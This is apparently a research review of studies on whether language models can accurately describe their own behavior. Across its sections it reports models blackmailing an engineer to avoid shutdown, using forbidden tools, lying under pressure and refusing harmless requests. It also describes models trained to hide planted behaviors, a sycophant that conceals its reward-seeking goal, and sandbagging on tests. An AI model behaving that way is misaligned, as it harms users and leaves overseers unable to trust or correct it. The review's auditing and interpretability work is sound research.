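Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from medicine, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11% to 37%. Randomness in the models' answers makes a perfect score impossible, but the scores were still far below the highest possible, which was 78% for Qwen3-32B (it scored 36%) and 91% for Gemma-3-27B (it scored 35%).

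They also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were better in all five model families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Another capable model's explanations could therefore have provided about 90% of the benefit. The remaining advantage is some evidence of privileged access. Part of it could come from reasoning available only to the original model, though the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which do not reason before answering.

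Some explanations made prediction worse. In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it swerved into the men.

The explanation left out gender, even though gender had changed the decision. But when models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common for changes in education or occupation than for changes in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had trouble putting complicated criteria into words and were not hiding social bias.

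These findings are compatible with Arcuschin and colleagues' results. An explanation can give the main reasons for a decision and still omit a factor that changes 3 decisions in 100. The omission would hardly affect a score based on prediction, but at a bank with a million applicants, that factor could change 30,000 decisions.

The dispute over self-explanations has continued since *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that self-explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection, and that tests should account for how both answers and explanations vary between runs. It also cites evidence that asking for an explanation can make a model's answers less accurate. If so, an explanation may describe a decision the model would not have made if it hadn't been asked to explain itself.

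### Questionnaires and everyday behavior

Users often want to know about a model's general tendencies, such as whether it is cautious, and not just why it made one choice. The categories of human personality tests may not suit language models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questions about things that language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers.

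Each of the 25 models answered every question 30 times, in a new conversation each time. A statistical analysis grouped the answers into five traits. Contreras then collected 2,500 responses to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them for the same traits. The table gives the correlation across models between self-reported traits and these ratings.

| Trait | What a high score means | Correlation with human ratings |
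|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and engages | .18 |
| Deference | Stays in scope, withholds judgment | −.10 |
| Guardedness | Cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | −.14 |
| Boldness | Original, confident, opinionated | .10 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | .40 |

The average correlation is .09. Noise in the ratings lowers the highest possible correlation to between .55 and .78, so it explains little of the gap. Guardedness is the clearest failure, because people rated this trait most consistently. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

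However, these correlations compare models with one another. A model that rates its caution 4 out of 5 does so without access to the other 24 models' answers, and it may use the scale differently. It could correctly report that it is more cautious about medical questions than about legal ones and still end up in the wrong place in the ranking. The study therefore shows that asking models how cautious they are is a poor way to choose between them, but it is weaker evidence about whether a single model can describe its own tendencies accurately.

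Contreras also found that self-reported responsiveness correlated at .53 with ratings by other language models, but at only .18 with human ratings of the same trait. Researchers who used only language models as judges could have mistakenly concluded that these self-reports were fairly accurate.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* compared models' self-reports with the advice they gave. To make the two comparable, the researchers reworded questionnaire items as statements about advice, beginning "I recommend that," and turned each one into up to 16 dilemmas. They compared self-reports with advice only on dilemmas that divided human raters, so that a model could not follow the obvious answer. All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time.

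Those two midpoints are not equivalent, because both options in the dilemmas were reasonable by design. But the self-ratings also often failed to predict which models would give more impulsive advice, and the difference in midpoints can't explain that.

People's stated values can also be poor predictors of their choices. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models and 55 people a standard questionnaire on ten values, such as security, tradition and benevolence. Both groups then responded to dilemmas based on Reddit posts by choosing among actions that each expressed a different value. The correlation between stated values and choices was .32 for the models and .41 for the 47 people who passed the attention checks.

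A correlation of .32 across only ten values is very imprecise. Testing ten models adds little precision, because every pair of models' choices correlated at .99 or more. The models' average choices also correlated at .99 with people's average choices. Since both groups' choices differed from their questionnaire answers in much the same way, part of the gap probably comes from the dilemmas. For example, the option that expresses "power" may often be bad advice, whatever the adviser's values.

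### Where stated preferences do predict behavior

Slama and colleagues found a much closer match with a narrower question. They had five models compare pairs drawn from 72 potential donation recipients and say which one they preferred. In separate conversations, they asked the models which one a user should give money to. The two rankings correlated at .94 to .98. When the models divided $100,000 among 36 recipients, their allocations still correlated with their stated preferences at .80 to .91.

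The two questions are similar, so a high correlation is less impressive than it would be for something like caution. But the preferences also predicted refusals, which the models were not asked about. The models refused to give donation advice more often when it involved recipients they liked less, with correlations of .57 to .83. The preferences had at most a small effect on the models' work. In the model with the clearest effect on reading questions, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred.

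The reasons models gave for refusing were less reliable than their stated preferences. On the reading questions, some models objected that helping would be cheating, even where the pattern of refusals suggested that the real reason was who would receive the help. A model could thus report its preference correctly in one conversation but give a different reason when it acted on that preference in another.

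*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that some of the agreement between self-reports and behavior within a single session comes from the shared context and not from a lasting disposition, so it is important to test the two in separate conversations. The link held up best across sessions for behavior that depends less on the immediate prompt, such as implicit bias. Giving models a persona made their self-reports more stable but no better at predicting behavior.

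An experiment in *Value Leakage* shows that a model can report its preferences accurately but misreport how they affect its choices. Models first rated how much they liked 100 leisure activities. In new conversations, a group of friends asked them to pick one of two activities from the list at random. GPT-5.5's ratings correlated at .82 with how often it picked each activity, so it had reported its preferences quite accurately. Yet the models usually presented their picks as random, or as their best attempt at randomness.

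Giving GPT-5.5 a clock to use as a source of random numbers lowered the correlation only to .53, because the model often decided what the digits meant after seeing them. With a simulated coin, which leaves less room for interpretation, the correlation fell to .14.

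## Is an accurate self-report about this model or about AI assistants in general?

GPT-5.5's ratings of leisure activities predicted which ones it later picked for a group of friends, but they might have predicted another model's picks just as well. If most AI assistants favor the same activities, a model can describe its own tastes correctly by describing what assistants in general like. The same is true of any native disposition that a model shares with other assistants.

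Models can draw on plenty of text for such a description. The web contains chatbot transcripts, articles about chatbots' flaws and decades of science fiction about thinking machines. Developers also publish accounts of how they want their models to behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) turned this constitution into training data for Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*. A model trained on the statement that Claude admits when it is unsure can repeat this about itself. The statement will be true if the rest of its training worked, but the model will not have used any information about its own conduct.

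Randomly planted preferences avoid this confound. For native dispositions, researchers need another way to tell whether an accurate report is about the model itself or about AI assistants in general.

### Asking about someone else

Blandfort and Pawar asked each model how often it would do something and how often "capable AI agents in general" would do it. The second question is a generic-subject control. If a model has self-knowledge, its answers about itself should predict its behavior better than its answers about agents in general.

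Their nine tests include the ones for giving in to objections, breaking an airline's rules and blackmail. Five others measure whether a model will choose an exam answer it believes is wrong because that answer earns more points, lie under pressure from its instructions, use a forbidden tool under growing pressure, hand an airline customer over to a human, or treat applicants differently because of demographic details such as age. The last measures exam accuracy.

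The simplest question described a situation and asked in how many of 100 similar situations the model would take a given action. In a more informed version, the model read the exact test items, such as an exam question and the user's objection, and predicted its behavior on each one. Blandfort and Pawar used one set of conditions to choose the settings for their questions, then scored the predictions once on a separate set. The table gives the average correlation between the predictions and a model's measured rates.

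| Answers used to predict a model's behavior | From a description of the situation | From the exact test items |
|---|---|---|
| Its own answers about itself | .04 | .24 |
| Its own answers about AI agents in general | .16 | .28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, averaged | .10 | .35 |

The models predicted their own behavior much better when they saw the test items. They predicted it about equally well whether or not the question was about them, since the difference between .24 and .28 is within the margin of error.

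The .04 is so low partly because models often predicted the same rate for every condition. The correlation is then undefined, and Blandfort and Pawar count it as 0. On the forbidden-tool test, every model gave the same denial for every condition.

The .35 is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it looks, because averaging several models' answers cancels out some of their individual errors, which gives the average an advantage over a single model's answers. For a fairer comparison, the researchers correlated each model's predictions from the test items with its own behavior and then with every other model's. The correlations averaged .27 with the model's own behavior and .25 with other models' behavior, a difference of only .02.

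Models did not predict their own behavior from past records any better than other models did. When models saw their measured rates on other conditions, their predictions for a new condition correlated .19 with their actual rates. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst, reached .28 with the same records. Claude may be better at using such records in general, so the researchers also had six smaller models read one another's records. Their predictions correlated .24 with actual behavior when they read their own record and .25 when they read another model's.

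The generic-subject control may fail if a model answers a question about agents in general by imagining what it would do itself. Both answers would then draw on self-knowledge, and comparing them would hide it. Blandfort and Pawar found a hint of this in their preliminary data. They showed models exam questions and asked them to predict the score of another, named model. The predictions correlated more with the predicting model's own results (.28) than with the named model's results (.21).

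But answers based on self-simulation should still fit the model that gave them better than they fit other models, and in the final data they did so by only .02. The researchers also rewrote the descriptions so that "you" did not appear before the final question, which should make a model less likely to imagine itself in the situation. Given only the description, its predictions then correlated .07 with behavior when the question was about itself and .06 when it was about a typical assistant. With the test items, the correlations were .37 and .38.

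### How much there was to know

If all the models behaved alike, a correct description of assistants in general would also be a correct description of each one, and no test could separate the two. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of each behavior is specific to a model. Write $r_{\text{pool}}$ for the correlation between a model's measured rates and the average rates of the other models, and $c$ for the noise ceiling. The model-specific share is

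$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

Suppose a model's rates of giving in on different exam subjects correlate at .60 with the other models' average, and the ceiling is .80. Dividing .60 by .80 gives .75, an estimate of the correlation without sampling noise in the model's rates. Squaring .75 gives the share of the real variance between subjects that the other models' average accounts for, about 56%. The remaining 44% is specific to this model.

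The next table compares this share with the accuracy of predictions from the exact test items, for the six tests with a published share.

| Test | Model-specific share | Answers about itself | Answers about agents in general | Others' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam accuracy | .04 | .43 | .40 | .62 |
| Wrong answers for points | .10 | .29 | .38 | .53 |
| Forbidden tools | .62 | .06 | .43 | .28 |
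| Handing over to a human | .69 | .22 | .02 | .21 |
| Demographic bias | .76 | .26 | .26 | .29 |
| Breaking airline rules | .97 | .11 | −.09 | .24 |

Models largely agree on which exam subjects are hard, so failing to find self-knowledge there is weak evidence that they lack it. The tests with large shares are more informative. On the two airline tests, models predicted their own behavior better when asked about themselves. But each of these tests has only seven conditions, and other models' answers about themselves predicted that behavior about as well or better.

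The share is an upper limit on what a model could report, because the model may be unable to describe some of its stable quirks. The share also depends on which models are compared. Adding close relatives of a model would probably lower its share, even if its behavior stayed the same.

All these correlations compare conditions within one model, so they do not test whether the model can accurately report that it gives in more than other models do. A model could report its general tendency accurately and still have a correlation near zero. Betley and colleagues had asked their risk-seeking models about general tendencies.

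Blandfort and Pawar argue that different models also give similar estimates of how often they misbehave. As evidence, they note that a model's reports are too low by almost exactly the same amount as the average of the other models' reports. However, this follows almost automatically from averaging over all the models. If three models report rates of 0%, 10% and 50%, the average is 20%. For each model, the average of the other two reports is 30%, 25% and 5%, which also averages 20%. The two figures would match however much the models differed, so it remains unclear whether a model's reports reflect how it compares with the others.

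### Lower numbers for "you"

On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for agents in general, or 9 points lower when they could see the test items. On exam accuracy they rated themselves 7 points higher, so they were not just giving lower numbers whenever the question was about them. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the final results, so it deserves somewhat less weight than the analyses they had planned.

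They describe the shift as flattering, but the flattering answer was sometimes closer to the truth. On the test that rewarded wrong answers, models understated their own rate by an average of 2 points, while their estimates for agents in general were 31 points above the rate measured for the model itself. Across all nine tests, asking about agents in general reduced the average understatement from 19 points to 7. The typical error stayed about the same, at 27 points compared with 25, because overestimates replaced some of the underestimates.

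The word "you" may change what the question means. In preliminary tests, 72% of the answers to individual questions about the model itself were exactly 0, compared with 49% when the researchers asked the same questions about a typical assistant. Blandfort and Pawar read many of the zeros as statements of policy ("I would not") instead of estimates of frequency. Such a statement can be sincere and still predict the model's behavior poorly.

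Explaining the test more fully made some denials stronger. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's estimate of how often it would choose a wrong answer for points fell from 75% to 0% after the researchers spelled out that this was the behavior they meant. One model began to make informative predictions about using forbidden tools when the question was phrased in slang and included the claim that models do this all the time, but the same wording did not work reliably on other models.

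### Frontier models and the signal that remained

Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were not detectably better than the smaller models at describing themselves. On the four tests suitable for comparing the two groups, the correlation between self-reports and behavior was .02 higher for these three models, but the 95% interval (−.12 to .17) is too wide to rule out a modest advantage. Across all 12 entries, models with higher exam scores tended to give more accurate self-reports (*r* = .48), but with so few entries this could easily be chance.

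Allowing the frontier models to reason before answering improved two models' item-based predictions, but it improved their answers about agents in general at least as much. The extra reasoning seems to have helped them work out what an assistant would do with a given question, rather than improving their self-knowledge.

A small signal remained after Blandfort and Pawar accounted for behavior that the models share. They calculated a partial correlation, which measures how closely a model's predictions track the part of its behavior that the other models' average does not explain. The correlation was .12 (interval .05 to .20) for predictions from the test items, and most of it came from demographic bias and giving in to objections. It was .04 for self-reports based only on a description, which is not clearly different from zero.

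This signal could be self-knowledge, but a model could also produce it by reading the test items well. The average of a few other models misses some general facts about how assistants respond, and a model that picks up on those facts gets credit for self-knowledge. As a more direct check on their preliminary data, the researchers subtracted each model's answer about agents in general from its answer about itself. They found no relation between this difference and how the model's behavior departed from the average, so at least some of the .12 is probably general knowledge.

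Blandfort and Pawar state several other limits. Models saw only the start of the long tool-use tasks, so poor predictions there may reflect how hard it is to foresee a long interaction. Asking for a single number may lose information when a model's answer would otherwise have been "it depends." The study also can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting. Of 13 predictions the researchers recorded before scoring the final data, nine held, one partly held and three failed. One failed prediction was that self-knowledge would be concentrated in the forbidden-tool and exam-accuracy tests.

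In some reports about giving in, models rated themselves firmest where they gave in most. A user who believed such a report would do worse than one who ignored it, but someone who had already measured part of the model's behavior could reverse the ranking and learn from it.

### Where the descriptions come from

Blandfort and Pawar suspect that models learn a shared picture of AI assistants from text about such assistants, since nothing in ordinary training rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies. They did not examine training data, but Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, did for statements about consciousness, using two families of small open models whose developers have released versions saved during training.

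The Pythia models were trained on the Pile, a text collection that predates widespread chatbot transcripts, and the OLMo 2 models were trained on newer web text similar to the Dolma collection. Šekrst followed the models through 66 versions saved during pretraining and the stages of OLMo 2's post-training. The table shows how often some phrases appear per billion tokens, the word-sized pieces of text that models process.

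| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma | Example dialogues for post-training | Preferred and rejected answers for post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

Šekrst had predicted that OLMo 2 would pick up the standard denial of feelings from newer web text, but it did not. At the end of pretraining, the model gave "feelings" a probability of .001 and "access" a probability of .96 as the next word after "As an AI language model, I don't have." Fine-tuning on the example dialogues, which contain far less text than the pretraining data, raised "feelings" to .25 and lowered "access" to .24. The next stage, training on preferred and rejected answers, halved how often the model claimed to be conscious when asked directly.

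Pretraining taught the model what a chatbot sounds like. When the pretrained model spoke as an AI, it was continuing a story about a chatbot 74% of the time. Post-training made the model speak as that character by default. This change depends heavily on the hidden markers that show whose turn it is in a conversation. Without them, the finished assistant spoke as an AI in only 5% of its responses, down from 34%.

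Its answers also changed with the wording. It answered no 23 times out of 25 when asked whether it was conscious, but yes 19 times out of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly. It described a human's day in 24 of the 25 diary entries it wrote as itself. These answers should have been much more consistent if it had a stable view of itself.

These models have at most 1.4 billion parameters, and their statements about consciousness may be largely unrelated to what larger models say about their own behavior. Tracing a phrase to its source also does not show that the model has no other information on the subject. People also learn from others how to talk about their feelings, as Šekrst points out, but there is independent evidence that their reports depend on what they feel.

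*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) examines these denials more broadly, across 115 models and 4,595 conversations. Each model named a creative writing prompt it would choose "purely for your own enjoyment," wrote a response, and then answered a survey about what the activity had been like. Models denied having preferences in 11% of conversations and denied having experiences in 18% of the surveys.

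These averages combine very different rates from different developers. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models gave denials 82% to 95% of the time at both points, and OLMo 2 models did so 82% to 87% of the time. Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never did. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 denied having preferences in 5% of conversations but denied having experiences in 85% of surveys. DeTure concludes that denial reflects each developer's training policy.

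If a model learns its self-reports from example dialogues, they can be specific to that model without being based on its behavior. Two models with similar preferences could answer differently because their developers chose different dialogues. A researcher who found that models from different companies describe themselves differently would therefore still need to check whether their behavior differs in the same ways.

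DeTure also argues that training a model to deny preferences it visibly has could make its other self-reports less reliable. But naming a writing prompt on request is weak evidence of a preference. GPT-5.5's ratings of leisure activities are better evidence because they predicted its later picks. "I have no preferences" would therefore be false of that model in the behavioral sense. No one has tested whether such denials spread to reports about other things. DeTure measured only whether models' statements are consistent with each other, not whether they are true.

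### When the description changes the behavior

So far, the worry has been that a model's self-description might match its behavior only by coincidence. The problem is harder if training on a description also produces the behavior it describes. The report is then accurate for a reason specific to this model, but it may not come from introspection.

Cognitive behavioral therapy draws on a theory that a core belief about oneself, such as "I am incapable", shapes how a person reacts to events, explains them and decides whether to keep trying. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) drew on this theory to ask whether training a model on one of these effects would produce the others.

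They fine-tuned ten open models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. All the reactions in a set came from the viewpoint of someone with one of six core beliefs, three negative (worthless, unlovable, incapable) and three positive (worthy, lovable, capable). At most 1.2% of the reactions contained a word that named the belief.

After the training, the models completed a questionnaire that offered six replies to each situation, one for each belief. On kinds of questions the training had not covered, they chose the reply matching their trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before. The largest shifts were mostly in direct statements about themselves and in the rules they said they lived by. The training had therefore changed how the models described themselves, although it consisted almost entirely of reactions that did not name the belief.

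The training also changed the models' behavior on unrelated tasks. When factual questions came with the option "I don't know," models trained on the belief that they were incapable chose it 7 to 16 percentage points more often than models trained on the belief that they were capable. Without that option, both groups answered about the same number of questions correctly, so the "incapable" models had not lost knowledge. On questions that both groups could answer, the "incapable" models chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often. They also gave up 9 to 14 points more often after learning of a mistake.

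If a researcher asks one of these models whether it gives up easily and it says yes, the answer will match its behavior. But the same few hundred sentences could have produced both the answer and the behavior, without the answer drawing on anything about how the model handles questions. Morris and Plunkett raised this problem, which they call causal bypassing, about planted tendencies. It could also affect native ones, because developers use first-person examples to give assistants their character.

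A description can have similar effects without training. When Wu and colleagues put the belief in the prompt instead, the most effective version reproduced the behavioral change in 14 of 16 task-model combinations. A chatbot whose instructions call it cautious may become more cautious and report that it is, even though the report only repeats its instructions.

The belief of being unlovable had no clear effect on behavior, and none of the beliefs changed how readily models conformed to others. The training prompt told each model that it was an ordinary person talking with a counselor. With an ordinary assistant prompt or no prompt, 44% to 88% of the shift in questionnaire answers remained.

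Kutasov and colleagues found a related effect in models much closer to commercial assistants. They were trying to stop Claude models from behaving badly in fictional dilemmas, including one where a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. One method was to train a model on documents that resemble ordinary pretraining text, including discussions of Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well. Training on a large set of these documents cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though none of the stories targeted blackmail.

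In smaller-scale tests, the improvement lasted through later training with rewards. Models that recalled more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less. Anthropic has used these methods on its production models since Claude Opus 4.5, so when one of those models describes its values correctly, the documents may have contributed to both the description and the behavior.

What a model says about itself and what it does need not change by the same amount. A model that had fully absorbed the documents might say it would never blackmail anyone, yet do so in 19% of runs. Kutasov and colleagues did not ask their models to predict their own blackmail rates, so the size of any gap is unknown.

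A generic-subject control can't detect this problem. If Claude's training data includes many documents about Claude, its answer about itself may differ from its answer about AI agents in general and predict its behavior better. A more suitable control is to ask another model, trained on the same documents, about Claude by name. Blandfort and Pawar tried a simple version by asking each of their six smaller models to predict how well every model would do on different exam subjects. The average correlation was .16 when a model predicted its own results by name and .15 when it predicted another's. Every other model predicted Llama 3.3's results better than Llama 3.3 did.

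Another approach would be to look for cases where a model's self-description differs from what its developer has published. Kutasov and colleagues found one. Models trained on the documents answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently, and the difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. They take this as a sign that the model has not fully adopted the Claude character. They did not report which answer better matched the model's behavior. If the answer about "you" did, that would be some evidence that the model was drawing on more than the published description.

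## What happens with dispositions that are planted but realistic?

Self-reports about randomly drawn shopping preferences are easy to grade, but these preferences have little in common with native dispositions such as flattery or cutting corners. Several teams have therefore built test cases that fall between the two. The table lists them in rough order of realism.

| Test case | Example | How researchers know the right answer |
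|---|---|---|
| Single quirk | Mentions tidal pools in any context | They wrote the training data that teaches it |
| Rare or conditional quirk, sometimes among distractors | Adds errors, but only when asked to fix spelling | They wrote the data, though some models never picked up the quirk |
| Behavior the model learned not to admit | Subtly favors Russia's interests in policy discussions | They planted it and then measured it |
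| Many behaviors serving one goal | Dozens of habits meant to earn high scores in training | They have a list of the habits and know the goal |
| Side effect nobody targeted | Refuses fewer harmful requests after unrelated fine-tuning | They measure the model before and after |
| Behavior present before report training | Gives Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise | They planted it first and left it out of the report training |

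The last two cases resemble native dispositions in different ways. Fine-tuning produced the side effect, but nobody chose it. The behavior in the last row resembles a native disposition because the model already had it when report training began, even though someone chose it.

### One adapter for hundreds of models

*Introspection Adapters*, published in April 2026, covers most of these cases. The researchers, many of them Anthropic fellows, usually started from Llama-3.3-70B. They made 682 fine-tuned versions in eight categories, each with a known behavior, such as downplaying fire risks or always choosing the cheapest home. They then trained a single "introspection adapter" to make any of these versions describe its own behavior.

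Each training example consists of a fine-tuned version, a question such as whether it has any unusual characteristics, and a correct answer in the first person. Let $M$ be the starting model, $\Delta_i$ the adapter that plants behavior $i$, and $A$ the introspection adapter. With $x$ for the question and $y$ for the correct answer, the training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_{M \oplus \Delta_i \oplus A}(y \mid x)\right]$$

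The symbol $\oplus$ means attaching an adapter, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all examples. The loss is large when the model, with both adapters attached, gives the correct description a low probability. Training changes only the introspection adapter $A$, not $M$ or any $\Delta_i$. Many versions of the model get similar questions but have different correct answers, so learning a single answer would not lower the loss much, and $A$ must therefore make the answer depend on $\Delta_i$.

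A second training stage is meant to reduce invented reports. The researchers set aside a tenth of the behaviors, had the adapted models describe them, and used a judge model to score each description from 1 to 10. They then built pairs of descriptions in which the better one scored at least 7 and the worse one at least 2 points lower. In other pairs, the better description was the true one and the worse one described an unrelated behavior. They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. This improved accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of behavior.

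The usual measure is the verbalization rate, the share of answers to direct questions that correctly describe the behavior. The blog version of *Introspection Adapters* acknowledges that this rate counts only true positives. A model could have a high rate and still make many false claims about itself.

### Simple quirks and rare ones

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) had introduced the basic method six months earlier in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. They made 4,760 versions of a model, each trained to talk about one topic, such as the NBA, when a message began with a secret code. They trained an adapter on 4,660 versions and asked the other 100 what topic they had been trained on. On a five-point scale, the adapter raised the average score from 1.21 to 4.76 for Qwen3-4B and from 1.12 to 4.82 for Gemma3-4B.

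But the topic and headline adapters each worked only on the kind of behavior they were trained to report. The headline adapter, which learned to report the headline behind a set of news stories, scored 4.22 and 4.56 on headlines but only 1.22 and 1.16 on hidden topics. The topic adapter did about as badly on headlines. An adapter trained to name the secret codes got none of 100 right, which is no better than guessing. Goel and colleagues suspect that working backward from a behavior to its trigger is harder than naming the behavior. If they are right, the method would be seriously limited for finding out when a model gives in to pushback, although a natural condition should be easier to guess than three random digits.

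*Introspection Adapters* used larger models and more varied behaviors, and the researchers consider model size the most important difference. They trained adapters on the same five categories for Qwen3 models of three sizes and tested them on behaviors held out from training. The verbalization rate rose from 37.7% for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) to 77.3% for the largest (14 billion). Without an adapter, the rate stayed below 10% at every size, so the larger models gained more from report training.

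Training on more varied behaviors also helped. For Qwen3-14B, the rate on held-out behaviors rose from 20.5% with one training category to 64.4% with seven, though part of this increase may have occurred because more of the tested behaviors were of a kind the adapter had already seen. On AuditBench, a separate collection of models with hidden behaviors, the rate rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five and then stopped improving.

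The choice of categories can matter as much as their number. When the researchers included harmless roles, such as a safety-focused medical expert, the average rate for Llama on AuditBench's harmful behaviors fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. They think the harmless roles biased the adapter toward harmless answers. An adapter's reports therefore depend partly on the model it describes and partly on which behaviors are common in its training data. Someone investigating a native disposition would not know which mixture of behaviors to train on.

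Even very small adapters worked fairly well. One that changed a single layer in the simplest possible way reached 68.9% of the full adapter's performance on Qwen3-14B. The researchers conclude that the model already contains the information and needs only a little help to express it. They also trained an adapter to answer yes or no when asked whether it had a particular behavior, and it was right more than 90% of the time. Yes-or-no questions are much easier for a model than open-ended ones, but the auditor has to know which behavior to ask about.

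The labels for conditional and rare quirks can be wrong. For rare quirks, only 6% to 15% of the training examples showed the behavior, and some models never showed it in tests. The researchers still trained the adapter to report it. For these models, a report marked correct describes the fine-tuning data but is false about the model's disposition. Leaving these models out made no clear difference to the results for Qwen3-14B, so they did little harm to the adapter. But a high score on rare quirks is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems, because the label may describe something the model does not do.

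### Behaviors that models learned to hide

A model with a dangerous disposition may not admit to it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 Llama models to test methods of finding such behaviors. They planted each of 14 behaviors in two ways, training some models on conversations that demonstrated the behavior and others on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which researchers had observed it.

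The models often confessed when asked, so the team trained them to stop. One language model tried to extract confessions, and another rewrote the answers that contained them to remove the admission. All the models trained on the rewritten answers, and half were also penalized for the original confessions. The team then tested each model in 50 scenarios and confirmed that it showed its planted behavior more strongly than ordinary Llama did, so the right answer was known from both the training and the test.

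*Introspection Adapters* compares auditing tools by having an investigator agent (Claude Haiku 4.5) question one of these models and submit ten guesses about its hidden behavior. The agent succeeds if any guess is right. It succeeded 59% of the time with an introspection adapter, 53% with the next best tool, and 44% with the best tool that examines the network's internal activity. The adapter elicited at least one correct description from 50 of the 56 models.

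That lead may now be smaller. The revised version of *AuditBench* reports a 58.0% success rate for a tool that has the model continue ordinary text outside a conversation format. With plain chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time.

The text-continuation tool worked best on models trained on documents describing their own behavior, with success rates above 80%. Those models could reveal the behavior by reproducing the documents rather than through self-knowledge. The same concern applies to Claude models trained on documents about Claude. Models trained only on demonstrations are a better test of self-knowledge, and they revealed their behavior less often.

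Introspection adapters also gave partial answers about models that other researchers had designed to be hard to audit. Nine models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher but otherwise behaved normally. The researchers had a language model condense each model's self-reports into a list of five likely behaviors. On average, the list included the correct behavior 57.8% of the time. The reports described the models' failure to refuse harmful requests but never mentioned the cipher. In one list counted as a success, the correct behavior came second, after a claim that the model downplays medical emergencies, which is a common false report from the adapter.

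Two other models, from an exercise by the UK AI Security Institute, deliberately underperformed on tests (sandbagging). Ten detection methods had failed to identify them reliably. With an introspection adapter, the models claimed some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of answers, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that do not sandbag. The details were usually wrong, and many answers mentioned a password, as in the adapter's training examples.

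One such answer is weak evidence. Sandbaggers made the claim only about twice as often as other models, so hearing it once would raise an auditor's estimate that a model was sandbagging from, say, 10% to about 19%. The study also had no harmless Llama models for comparison, and the two sandbaggers may have shared some irrelevant feature with the models used to train the adapter.

### Many habits with one purpose

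The behaviors in AuditBench are separate, but a native disposition may show up as many small habits with a common cause. For example, an assistant disposed to seek approval might flatter users, agree too quickly and hide its mistakes. The reward-model sycophant is a language model trained to have this structure. It learned to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during post-training. Its 52 known behaviors all serve the goal of a high score, and it was also trained to conceal that goal.

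In *Introspection Adapters*, the sycophant admitted to 2 of the 52 behaviors when asked 100 general questions without an adapter. With the adapter, it admitted to 16. Its training had not directly taught one of the 16, so the model was not simply listing habits from its training data.

The model never said that it was trying to earn a high score. The adapter was trained on examples that each named a single behavior, which may have taught it to report specific habits instead of looking for a common purpose. The 14 additional admissions would still give an auditor a good start on finding the pattern. But the result suggests that a model can correctly describe some of its behavior without reporting the underlying disposition.

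### Side effects of fine-tuning

Developers often change a model in ways they did not intend. For example, training on wrong trivia answers made some versions of GPT-4.1 harmful in unrelated situations. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tested whether models can report broad behaviors that result from narrow training data.

They studied eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, three of which had developed broader behaviors than their data showed:

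- The first trained on false answers to trivia questions and, under certain instructions, began giving false answers to direct questions of any kind.
- The second trained on recipes, with poison added to the ones for fish, and began giving other harmful advice when a prompt mentioned the sea.
- The third trained on matching numbers to former German cities and began bringing up German nationalism.

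The researchers had chosen these datasets because earlier work had found such side effects, so they expected to see them. But no training example showed the broad behavior. Kutsyk and Zieliński checked that each model had developed this behavior.

Their method, SAR, trains a new reporting adapter for every model and needs the data used to fine-tune that model. It first averages the model's activations on prompts from that data and subtracts the average for neutral prompts. The difference is a direction that should represent what the model learned. Training then minimizes three terms:

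$$L = L_{\text{text}} + a\,L_{\text{behavior}} + b\,L_{\text{English}}$$

The first term, $L_{\text{text}}$, teaches the model to continue general statements about itself, such as "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual is that…" The second, $L_{\text{behavior}}$, moves its activations toward the learned direction as it answers. The third, $L_{\text{English}}$, keeps it describing the behavior in clear English instead of performing it, for example by replying in French. The factors $a$ and $b$ weight the last two terms.

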